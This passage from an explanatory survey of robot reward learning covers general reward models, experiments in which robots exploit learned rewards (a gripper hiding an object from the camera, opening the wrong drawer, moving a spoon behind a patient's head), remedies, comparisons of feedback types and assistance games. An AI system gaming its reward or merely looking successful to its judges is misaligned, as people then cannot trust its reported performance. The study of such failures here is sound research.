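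Liang and colleagues produced most of their comparisons automatically, in three ways:

- They paired a better attempt at a task with a worse one, such as a success with a failure.
- They paired a video that matches the instruction with one of a different task.
- They paired a normal video with a version in which part of it runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

People made few of these judgements, even indirectly, though some pairs rely on RoboArena scores. The network looks at both videos together and gives a single answer, instead of scoring each clip separately and comparing the totals with the Bradley-Terry formula. The robot still learns from the progress output, which the comparisons improve by training the layers that all three outputs share.

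To test this, the researchers had models rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts in scenes absent from the training data. They scored the rankings from −1 (fully reversed) to 1 (correct). A version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding recordings of failures raised it to 0.64. A version that used the Bradley-Terry formula instead of the joint comparison scored only 0.33. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so both its method and its larger dataset seem to have helped.

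Robometer compares less favourably on RoboReward's own test, where a version of it trained on the same data was off by 0.75 points. That is better than the RoboReward model of the same size (0.85) but worse than the larger one (0.67).

Liang and colleagues also had a physical arm practise taking a bowl out of a dish rack. The starting policy, π0, succeeded 20% of the time. After about 45 minutes of practice, it succeeded 85% of the time with rewards from Robometer and 55% with rewards from the smaller RoboReward model. RoboReward often gave the highest reward for picking up the wrong object, and the next section looks at what happens when a policy exploits such errors. The task was harder for RoboReward because it was designed to judge finished attempts, and here it also had to decide when an attempt was finished. The study did not include rewards from a person.

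Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained separate models for comparison, progress and completion, so that they could test each kind of output by itself. In simulation, all three improved on a policy that had only imitated demonstrations, and the progress model helped most. The three projects differ in what they learn from:

| | Training labels | Output | Role of comparisons |
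|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | Scores from 1 to 5 for whole attempts | One score from 1 to 5 | None |
| Robometer | Progress, completion, and which of two videos is better | Progress and completion in each frame, and a choice between two videos | Improve the progress output |
| Wu and colleagues | The order of frames within a video | Three separate models | One model compares an earlier frame with a later one |

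None of these labels would teach a robot to keep coffee away from a laptop, because a demonstration that carries the coffee over the laptop gets the same completion mark and steadily rising progress labels as one that goes around it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not learn to predict safety-critical states and cannot sense contact forces. General reward models can take over much of the marking of attempts as successes or failures, but the owner still has to supply preferences about how the robot does the task.

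An owner's comparisons could in principle adapt such a model. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer further on about 11,000 recordings of successful and failed attempts, its ranking score on that kind of data rose from 0.44 to 0.80. A household would supply far fewer examples, so the model would have to learn the owner's wishes from a few well-chosen questions.

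## What happens when a robot optimises a learned reward?

In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people compare clips of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to grasp it. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the illusion worked because the judges saw the scene from only one angle. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

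Presumably some early attempts happened to put the hand in front of the object, and people preferred those clips. The reward model then scored that position highly, and reinforcement learning made it more common. The robot didn't need to know that anyone was watching. *When Your AIs Deceive You* uses the term "deceptive inflation" for performance that looks better than it is because training rewarded what people saw instead of what happened.

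In that case the judges were wrong and the reward model learned their mistake. A reward model can also learn the wrong criterion from correct judgements, which leads to the same kind of reward hacking.

### Why training finds the errors

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts at a task and five succeed. A reward model gives high scores to those five and, by mistake, to ten of the failures. It scores 99% of the attempts correctly, but two thirds of the attempts with high scores are failures. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so it will mostly reinforce failures. Giving a low score to a successful attempt usually does less harm, because the robot can still learn from the other successes.

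*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows an extreme case. A general vision-language model, with no extra training for the job, supplied the only reward for a task called Assemble-Nut. The model often gave a reward for success before the task was complete. The robot's rewards rose during training, but it never completed the task.

Developers often try to limit such damage by penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

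E[R̂(τ)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here R̂(τ) is the reward model's score for a whole trajectory and π₀ is the starting policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the trajectories of the two policies differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy is

π(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(R̂(τ)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the old frequency of each outcome by the exponential of its score divided by λ, and then rescales.

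In a hypothetical example, the starting policy succeeds 20% of the time, handles the wrong object 15% of the time and fails in some other way 65% of the time. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2. With λ = 0.5, multiplying each starting probability by e^(score/λ) gives 0.20 × e^1.6 = 0.99, 0.15 × e^1.5 = 0.67 and 0.65 × e^0.4 = 0.97. Dividing each product by their sum gives new probabilities of about 38%, 26% and 37%. The success rate nearly doubles, but the robot also handles the wrong object more often, up from 15% to 26%, even though the reward model ranks the three outcomes correctly.

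The table shows what happens as the penalty shrinks, and what would change if the reward model scored the wrong object at 0.85, slightly higher than it scores success.

| λ | Success (wrong object scores 0.75) | Wrong object | Success (wrong object scores 0.85) | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 26% | 36% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 31% | 45% | 55% |
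| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 10% | 90% |

When λ is large, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average for all attempts, which is 0.40 in the first case. Handling the wrong object easily exceeds this average because most other attempts achieve nothing. When λ is very small, only the highest score matters. In the second case, success therefore rises at first and then collapses.

### The wrong drawer

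*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current reward models have this effect. A simulated arm had to open a cabinet's middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres while the drawer above it was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

The policy was a diffusion policy first trained on demonstrations, which then practised for 5,040 attempts in each training run. When Robometer's scores were the reward (the general reward model described in the previous section), success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. When the reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

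Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical arm without further training, making 120 attempts for each row of the table. The last row shows a repair described below.

| Reward during practice | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
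| RoboReward (larger model) | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, re-rendered | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled after training with Robometer's reward but stayed near 10% after training with true task completion as the reward. The gap is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so its direction is more certain than its size. The arm's success rates after training are too close to rank.

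Robometer therefore has much the same weakness its developers had found in RoboReward. Training with Liang and colleagues' full published recipe also raised wrong-drawer failures, by 11.1 points. That recipe adds progress scores and ends an attempt once Robometer detects success.

### Why the usual checks passed

Robometer passed the two checks a developer would normally make before trusting a reward model. It could tell successes from failures, and the robot using it succeeded more often as it practised.

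If we pick one success and one failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gives the success a higher score 85% of the time. But of the 424 failures in the test, 352 were other failures, most of which made little progress, and only 72 involved the wrong drawer. Robometer ranked successes above the other failures 91.4% of the time, and above wrong-drawer failures 53.9% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is the weighted average:

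(352/424) × 91.4% + (72/424) × 53.9% = 85%

The average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. By the formula, both successes and wrong-drawer failures should become more common. The robot did succeed more often, but its success rate didn't show what else it had learned. In a second set of runs, which started from a different policy, of the attempts that had previously failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

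Luo and colleagues also rescored stored videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", Robometer scored every kind of attempt close to 0.01, so it does take account of the type of task. But with "open the top drawer", it gave an average of 0.75 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 0.60 to attempts that opened the top one. It apparently doesn't match the words "top" and "middle" to the right drawers. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on more failures in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

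### A prediction made before training

Luo and colleagues worked out their explanation of Robometer's drawer results after training, so they tested it on a second simulated task and wrote down their predictions beforehand. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby.

The starting policy chose between the cubes largely by position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. In this task, the relevant comparison is therefore between the scores for stacking the decoy and stacking the target, not between the decoy's score and the average attempt's. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was.

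| Position of the target | Decoy | Prediction | Decoy stacked, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly the same red | More decoy stacks | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Nearly the same red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Nearly the same red or blue, in separate attempts | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. The first two settings differ only in where each cube is, so an engineer who tested only the second would have concluded that Robometer was safe to use. In the third setting, Robometer gave the blue decoy a low enough score to make the target's position the better choice overall.

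The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. In the drawer task, it predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 points, and over eight runs they rose by 10.2. For another reward, it predicted that success would rise by 27.7 points, and it rose by 15.5. The formula only accounts for changes in how often the robot does things it could already do, while real training also produces new behaviour.

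### Putting the other objects back

The repair removes the credit a robot gets for moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. After each attempt, the computer restores the simulator to each moment shown in the reward model's video frames, puts every unnamed object back where it started, and redraws the frames for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, and the instruction didn't name that drawer, the new frames show it closed.

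On the drawer task, the repaired reward worked about as well as rewarding true completion. In the stacking setting where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, it cut them to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement comes from restoring the objects.

A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, failed on the drawer task. With the starting policy, the robot had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule removed nearly all the reward for doing the task. After training with the rule, the robot succeeded in 25 of 512 attempts, down from 88.

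The repair requires a simulator, because nobody can return a real kitchen to its earlier state after every attempt. The policies can still run on a physical robot afterwards, as the last row of the drawer table shows. The repair also hides side effects. If the robot knocked the laptop off the table while delivering coffee, the simulator would put the laptop back before the reward model saw the picture. The repair would therefore suit a robot that confuses objects, but preventing damage to them would require a separate penalty.

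### When the reward model uses the wrong clue

Robometer ignored a relevant word. A reward model can also rely on something irrelevant that happened to accompany good behaviour in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion. It is the same causal confusion that made a copying network brake in response to the brake light.

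In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated tasks to study what happens when a robot optimises a learned reward. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so they contained no human mistakes.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
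|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones, so the reinforcement learning had successfully optimised them. In the feeding task, almost every training attempt brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of a shorter distance to the mouth. If we count centimetres in front of the mouth as negative, the model correctly scores a spoon at 0 higher than one at −10, but it scores a spoon at +10, behind the patient's head, higher still. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

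In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement had been slightly more common in good attempts, and spinning let the robot reach speeds far beyond any in the comparisons. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a lot. It did not help in the feeding task, because the reward model needed the misleading input, which was the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

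Leaving out a relevant input can be just as harmful. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot spilled it before bringing the spoon to the mouth. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had that information. A policy without information about the food still succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward. So a reward model may need to observe more than the robot does. For example, the reward model for a coffee robot would probably need to detect spilled liquid, even if the robot itself might not.

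### What an accuracy test can tell

Some evidence suggests that accuracy tests are useful. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues compared versions of a reward model from different stages of training and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on new recordings and the robot's eventual performance. They concluded that such a test is a good guide to how well a robot will learn.

Tien and colleagues found that some of their reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Luo and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Fluri and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, to support the point that a reward model with a low error can still lead to a policy far worse than the best one.

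A reward model can have a low average error and still teach a robot the wrong behaviour, because the error is averaged over a particular set of recordings. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one recording in 10,000 shows a robot waving a spoon behind someone's head. If the reward model gives that recording 1 instead of 0, its average error rises by only 0.0001, but reinforcement learning can make the robot wave the spoon in every attempt.

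These findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues included poor reward models, and replacing a poor one with a good one usually helps. An accuracy test is less useful for deciding whether a fairly accurate model is safe to optimise, since its remaining errors may involve behaviour that is rare or absent in the test.

### Rewarding the step before the goal

A reward model can also go wrong by treating a step towards the goal as valuable in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use an abstract three-state example to show how much damage this can do. The example could describe a coffee robot.

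The robot gets a reward of 0 per step while it waits for someone to want coffee, which takes 100 steps on average. It then holds a full cup for one step, with a reward of −1 because the coffee may spill, and gets a reward of 20 for delivering it. A robot that always delivers averages 0.19 per step. The worst policy is to hold the full cup forever, which averages −1 per step.

Suppose the reward model gives holding the cup +1 instead of −1 but is otherwise correct. Under the learned reward, a robot that delivers earns only 0.21 per step, because it waits so long for the next order. A robot that never lets go of the cup earns 1 per step. Never letting go is therefore the best policy under the learned reward, even though it is the worst under the true reward.

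Comparisons can lead to this error. Someone who sees a clip end with a full cup on its way to a desk may prefer it because they expect a delivery. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the reward it contains plus the value of the situation in which it ends, but that the reward function is learned as if people counted only the reward in the clip. They prove that, if people compare single steps from the same starting situation, the learned reward for each situation equals its long-term value plus a constant. In the example, maximising the learned reward gives the worst possible result.

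In the previous section, mistaking an action's advantage for its reward did little harm because an advantage is never positive, so a robot can't accumulate reward by waiting. But a reward for being in a promising situation can be positive at every step, so a robot can accumulate it by staying there.

The theory assumes that the robot can't return to the real goal often and that it can easily stay in a situation that looks promising but earns little reward. The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from video games. Marklund and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) with the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there because its learned reward was high there.

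Progress rewards for robots could create the same incentive, because a robot that stops at 90% progress could collect 0.9 at every step. Robometer's published recipe avoids this by subtracting 1 per step until it detects success. A robot that stops at 90% then loses 0.1 per step, so it does better by finishing. This depends on detecting success correctly. In simulated drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that the detector registered success in 73% of successful attempts and 89% of wrong-drawer failures.

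### Which remedies help?

Staying near the starting policy protects against the worst outcomes. In the invented example with the wrong object at 0.85, stopping at λ = 0.1 leaves a robot that succeeds 45% of the time instead of 10%. But staying close doesn't remove the incentive. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased at every stage of training with Robometer. In the runs from their second starting policy, stopping after a quarter of the training would have prevented most of the 3.8-point rise in those failures, but also most of the 8.4-point rise in success.

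Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty for entering situations unlike those in the reward model's training data. A second network estimated how unfamiliar each situation was. Performance got even worse, apparently because the robot could now exploit errors in both networks. Tien and colleagues still think another version of the penalty might work.

New human labels can help with behaviour that the old ones didn't cover, but only if the judges can see what is wrong. People were still supplying new comparisons when the gripper learned its illusion. Even correct labels may not be enough. In an experiment they describe as preliminary, Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds of further training on the reward model. In each round, they took ten new attempts from the latest policy and compared them with each other and with the old ones. The reward model predicted comparisons well throughout, but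 the robot still performed poorly.

Labels of specific outcomes worked better in the drawer task. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled attempts, including some by policies that had already trained on learned rewards. When the robot practised with this classifier as its reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. The simulator supplied the labels, but a person watching the attempts could have done so. But the classifier works for only one task, and general reward models are meant to make such labelling unnecessary.

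A check before training takes less work. Luo and colleagues let the starting policy make between 120 and 512 attempts, label the outcomes, and compare the reward model's average score for each kind of failure with its average for the attempts that failure competes with. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, in seven of them before training. It needs no simulator, since a person can label the videos. On recordings from the physical arm, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have flagged the problem there too.

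But it covers only failures that the starting policy already produces and that someone has thought to count. It would probably not have caught the spinning arm if the starting policy never spun it. So developers also need to watch the robot during training and measure outcomes without the reward model.

For the coffee robot, someone would have to count passes over the laptop as a separate outcome. Suppose that in 200 practice deliveries the robot goes around the laptop 60 times, passes over it 40 times and fails to deliver 100 times. A reward model based only on delivery might give 0.8 to both routes and 0.1 to the failures, for an average of 0.45. Passes over the laptop would score well above this average, so practice with this reward would make them more common.

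## Which approach does better on the same task or for the same human effort?

People took less than an hour to make the roughly 900 comparisons that taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Zhao and colleagues took about ten minutes to record the 50 demonstrations that ACT needed for one of its tasks. These figures don't show which method uses people's time better, because the tasks were different and the robots had different things to learn. A fair comparison needs either a common measure of what each kind of feedback conveys or an experiment that tests several kinds on the same task.

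### One formula for every kind of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all feedback as a choice. The person picks an option c from a set of options C, and a rule ψ, the grounding function, translates each option into a robot trajectory. The noisy-rational model then gives the probability of the choice:

P(c | θ) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′))), summing over every option c′ in C

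Only the options and the translation differ from one kind of feedback to another.

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | Trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of the two trajectories shown | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Any trajectory they could have performed | That trajectory |
| Push on the arm | Any push | The planned path, bent smoothly by the push |
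| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or the planned path |
| Instruction | Any instruction | One that fits the instruction, picked at random |
| Praise or blame | Praise or blame | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

The formula is most useful for feedback that doesn't look like a statement about rewards. Suppose the owner switches the arm off just as it is about to carry the coffee straight over the laptop. Leaving the coffee undelivered has a return of −1.5. With β = 5, an owner who cares only about path length would switch the arm off 8% of the time, because the straight delivery is worth −1.0 to them. An owner with a laptop weight of −2 would do so 82% of the time. If the robot initially assigned equal probability to the two kinds of owner, the probability that the laptop matters rises to 92%.

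The robot can also easily combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, provided they are independent once the reward is fixed. As before, one demonstration of the short detour raises the belief from 50% to 83%. If the owner then picks the short detour over the straight line in one comparison, the belief rises to 96%. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback a person chooses is also evidence. An owner who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the arm probably thought a nudge was not enough.

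The weak point is the set of options the person is assumed to choose from. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that, for a demonstration, the sum over options covers a huge and possibly infinite number of trajectories. It proposes treating feedback as orderings instead, so that a demonstration ranks above certain other trajectories. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, that the robot has to guess which options the person had. An owner who can't use the keyboard to steer the arm around the laptop may just demonstrate the straight line. A robot that assumes they could have taken the detour will conclude that they don't mind the risk to the laptop.

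### Counting bits

The formula also gives a common measure, which Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use to choose questions. The information that a choice conveys about the reward is

I = H(c) − E[H(c | θ)]

The first term measures how uncertain the robot is about what the person will choose. The second measures how unpredictable the choice would still be to someone who knew what the person wants. Since the first term can't exceed log₂ of the number of options, a choice between two trajectories conveys at most 1 bit, and a choice among 16 conveys at most 4.

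A demonstration conveys 4 bits only if all 16 trajectories seem equally likely beforehand and the person's goal determines which one they perform. If they perform the best trajectory half the time and otherwise one of the other 15 at random, it conveys only about 1.05 bits. Two comparisons, each answered correctly 90% of the time, convey about as much. If 16 possible goals lead to only four trajectories, even a perfect demonstrator conveys at most 2 bits.

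In the coffee example with two candidate rewards, a demonstration conveys 0.45 bits and the best comparison 0.46. The demonstration has more options but doesn't convey more, because there is only 1 bit to learn and the long detour is unlikely under both rewards. The owner might as well answer a comparison question here, since that is less work than steering the arm.

This measure counts only information about the reward. A demonstration also shows in detail how to move the arm, which behaviour cloning needs and a comparison barely conveys. A robot that can't yet grasp a cup will learn little from being told which of two failed grasps was better.

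With unlimited feedback and people who never make mistakes, comparisons narrow down the reward further than demonstrations do. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. A demonstration shows only that one trajectory is at least as good as the others from the same starting point, whereas comparisons can rank any two trajectories. Demonstrations could show whether the laptop weight is below −2.5 only when books blocked the short detour. With comparisons, the robot can find this out on the usual table by asking the owner to choose between the straight line and the long detour.

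### Demonstrate first, then compare

These results suggest using demonstrations for a rough idea of the reward and comparisons for the details. Jeon and colleagues tested this in simulated grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colour of each square and the simulated person never made mistakes. At each of ten steps, their algorithm requested either a demonstration or a comparison, depending on which was expected to rule out more candidate rewards. It favoured demonstrations early on and comparisons later. The mixture led to better behaviour in new grids than demonstrations alone, and needed fewer steps than comparisons alone. However, each request counted as one step, and a demonstration usually takes a person longer than a comparison.

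In another example, a robot arm has to balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. There were 1,371 candidate sets of weights at the start. A designer's rough reward, which worked in two scenes, ruled out many of them. One improved trajectory and one comparison then left only candidates that produced the right motion in all four scenes. Three kinds of feedback were enough because the reward had just three known features.

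Bıyık and colleagues used the same order in a method called DemPref. The robot forms an initial belief about the weights from demonstrations, then refines it with comparisons. They proved that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse, because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it is given, but a robot that has already seen one can choose more informative comparisons. In simulation, this order had a consistent but small advantage.

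Having even one demonstration made a larger difference. Using only comparisons, the robot needed 30 in a driving simulator, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 with a simulated arm to estimate the reward as well as it did with one demonstration and ten comparisons. The demonstration thus replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. More demonstrations did not always help. On the arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, the robot learned more slowly with three than with one, because three made it too confident in a wrong reward.

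Fifteen people then tried two ways of teaching a physical Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block:

- For inverse reinforcement learning, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard.
- For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons.

After participants taught the arm with each method, the system trained a policy in simulation on the learned reward, and the arm performed the task in a changed scene. Participants judged the DemPref robot significantly better at the task and preferred to use that system again. Many of them had struggled to steer the arm. The robot that learned only from demonstrations often did not reach for the goal. In several cases, this was because it had learned to avoid the block so strongly that it stayed away when the block was closer. Bıyık and colleagues expect that better features and more varied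 training scenes would have prevented this.

The study does not show which method makes better use of a person's time, because the researchers chose the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons so that a simulated learner would do about equally well with either. Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier, and several complained about waiting while the computer generated each question, which took about 45 seconds, or 11 minutes for 15 questions. In a later study with 12 people and the same arm, participants found questions easier when the robot chose them by expected information than when it used the older method DemPref used in this study.

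Comparisons can also reveal preferences that even skilled demonstrators don't act on. Bıyık and colleagues cite work by Basu and colleagues (2017), which suggests that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Better steering controls would not make demonstrations reflect this preference, because people would still be demonstrating their own driving.

### Doing better than the demonstrators

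People can also rank demonstrations they have already recorded. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) used such rankings in a method called T-REX. According to *TROFI* (2025), T-REX trains a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of clips from the demonstrations, treating the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as preferred.

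Suppose three demonstrations of a robot carrying an object pass over the laptop for 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 metres, ranked from worst to best. Behaviour cloning would produce something like the average, 0.3 metres. A reward model can learn from the ranking that less distance over the laptop is better, and the robot may then avoid the laptop altogether, which none of its teachers did.

Ranking demonstrations takes less effort than recording them. Ranking 12 demonstrations gives 66 pairs for training, although the ranking contains at most 29 bits of information because most of the pairs follow from others. On Atari games, T-REX clearly outperformed its demonstrators, as well as behaviour cloning and other forms of inverse reinforcement learning. It was robust to modest errors in the ranking. It also worked without human rankings when the demonstrations came from a program that was still learning,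 because later attempts tend to be better and their order can therefore serve as the ranking.

Even so, the trend may not continue in the right direction. The simulated feeding robot that moved a spoon behind a patient's head had also learned a trend that held throughout its data. If the better demonstrations of carrying coffee were also slower, a T-REX robot might learn to deliver it as slowly as possible.

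### Cooperation against imitation in Minecraft

The best direct test of cooperation against imitation used a video game that Laidlaw and colleagues designed for AssistanceZero. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and both can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. The pair earns 1 point for each change that brings the grid closer to the plan and loses 1 for each change in the wrong direction.

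Standard reinforcement learning did badly. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero makes the problem easier by separating prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that plays Go and chess, with a neural network that looks at everything both players have done so far and predicts four things:

- which block belongs in each position
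- what the player will do next
- which actions are promising for the assistant
- how much reward is still to come

A search then simulates possible sequences of moves, using the predicted house to score them and the player's predicted moves to work out what happens next. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to match the actions the search favoured, the player's actual moves and the true house.

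Training an assistant takes too many games for real people to play, so it needs a simulated player. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games, nine of them with an experienced human helper. A player cloned from these recordings finished 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while real people finished 95%, probably because the clone's errors compounded. Adding a search for useful moves raised the clone's figure to 91%. Players trained only to maximise reward finished at least 99% of a house within ten minutes, on average, but they predicted real people's moves poorly, and the assistants trained with them were the worst. One of these players approximated the noisy-rational model, on which much of the theory of cooperation relies.

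The table shows two tests on houses that were not in the training data. The first used the cloned player and the second used the player with search. "Actions" counts the blocks the simulated player placed or broke.

| Simulated player | Assistant | Player's actions | House finished | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| Cloned | Best standard reinforcement learning | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
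| Cloned | AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |
| With search | None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| With search | Imitates players | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| With search | Imitates players, then a human helper | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| With search | AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

In the first test, AssistanceZero saved the player 42 of 200 actions, and the pair finished more of the house. The standard method's best result came from rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the player from acting to take those actions itself.

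The second test compares cooperation with imitation. One assistant learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a player's next action without seeing the plan, and acted when it was confident, much like autocomplete in a code editor. The other started from the same network and then learned to copy the human helper. Neither helped much. The first assistant predicted what the player was about to do, which is a poor way to find useful work the player isn't doing. For the second, a human helper was a better example to imitate, but it had only nine recorded games to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings, so careless tuning is an unlikely explanation, but they did not test whether hundreds of recorded games would have closed the gap.

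Sixteen real players then built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three helpers, in varying order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the copy of the human helper at 1.7 and an expert human at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its response to corrections impressed several players. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

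For the same recorded human effort, cooperation clearly beat imitation in this game. But AssistanceZero also practiced with an exact score, which the imitators did not use. During training, the computer knew the plan of the house and could mark every block right or wrong. The test houses were new, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. To train a kitchen robot this way, its makers would need a realistic collection of things owners might want, a way to score each of them, and a simulated owner who behaves like a real one. If the collection included nothing about laptops, the robot would probably have trouble understanding why its owner pushed it away from one.

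### Learning the reward first, or while helping

In reward modelling, the robot usually learns the reward before acting on it, while in an assistance game it learns what the person wants as it helps. Shah and colleagues argued for the assistance approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Laidlaw and colleagues also describe its advantages. The assistant can consider several possible goals, do whatever is useful under all of them, and ask or wait when they conflict. In Minecraft, for example, it can dig out the foundation once the player has outlined it and leave the decorations until it knows more.

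In the coffee example, the robot can weigh asking a question in the same calculation as moving. If it thinks the laptop weight is equally likely to be 0 or −2, its best route without asking is the short detour, with a return of −1.3. If it knew the weight, it would take the straight line for 0 and the short detour for −2, for an average return of −1.15. So it should ask if the penalty for interrupting the owner is less than 0.15. It can pick up the cup before asking, because it has to do that whatever the answer is.

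A robot that learns the reward first can also take into account the effort of answering its questions. DemPref stops asking when the expected information no longer justifies that effort. But information isn't always useful. Learning whether the laptop weight is −2 or −2.4 could yield up to 1 bit, even though the robot would take the same route either way. A robot that plans for the owner's reward has no reason to ask about that difference.

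Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the true goal and not on a person's approval. This holds in Minecraft, where the computer compares the blocks with the plan. In a kitchen, someone or something has to judge whether the robot served the owner's goal, and a robot trained on those judgements could again learn to look successful, like the gripper that hid the object from the camera.

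The main drawback is the computation required. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed that finding the best assistant for a person with a fixed policy amounts to solving a POMDP, a planning problem with hidden information. AssistanceZero finds good approximate solutions but doesn't guarantee the best one.

The other drawback of assistance games is that they need an accurate model of the human. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still finding out what they like, as someone might with a new coffee machine. An assistant with the right model of how they learn improved their results. An assistant that assumed they already knew what they liked and only made random mistakes could leave them worse off than having no assistant. Reward modelling also needs a human model, but only of how people answer questions about recordings, while an assistance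 game needs a model of how they act and react throughout the task.

The Minecraft study did not include an assistant trained by reward modelling, so it can't show whether these advantages outweigh the disadvantages. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that in reward modelling for language models, people compare single responses, which in Minecraft would mean judging whether the assistant should have stepped left or up. This is less of a problem for robot arms, because people can compare whole deliveries. But among these studies, only Bıyık and colleagues ran a test on a physical robot, and they compared ways of learning a reward. They did not include behaviour cloning or a robot trained in an assistance game, and they did not give each method the same amount of a person's time.

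## How do current robots combine demonstrations, corrections and rewards?

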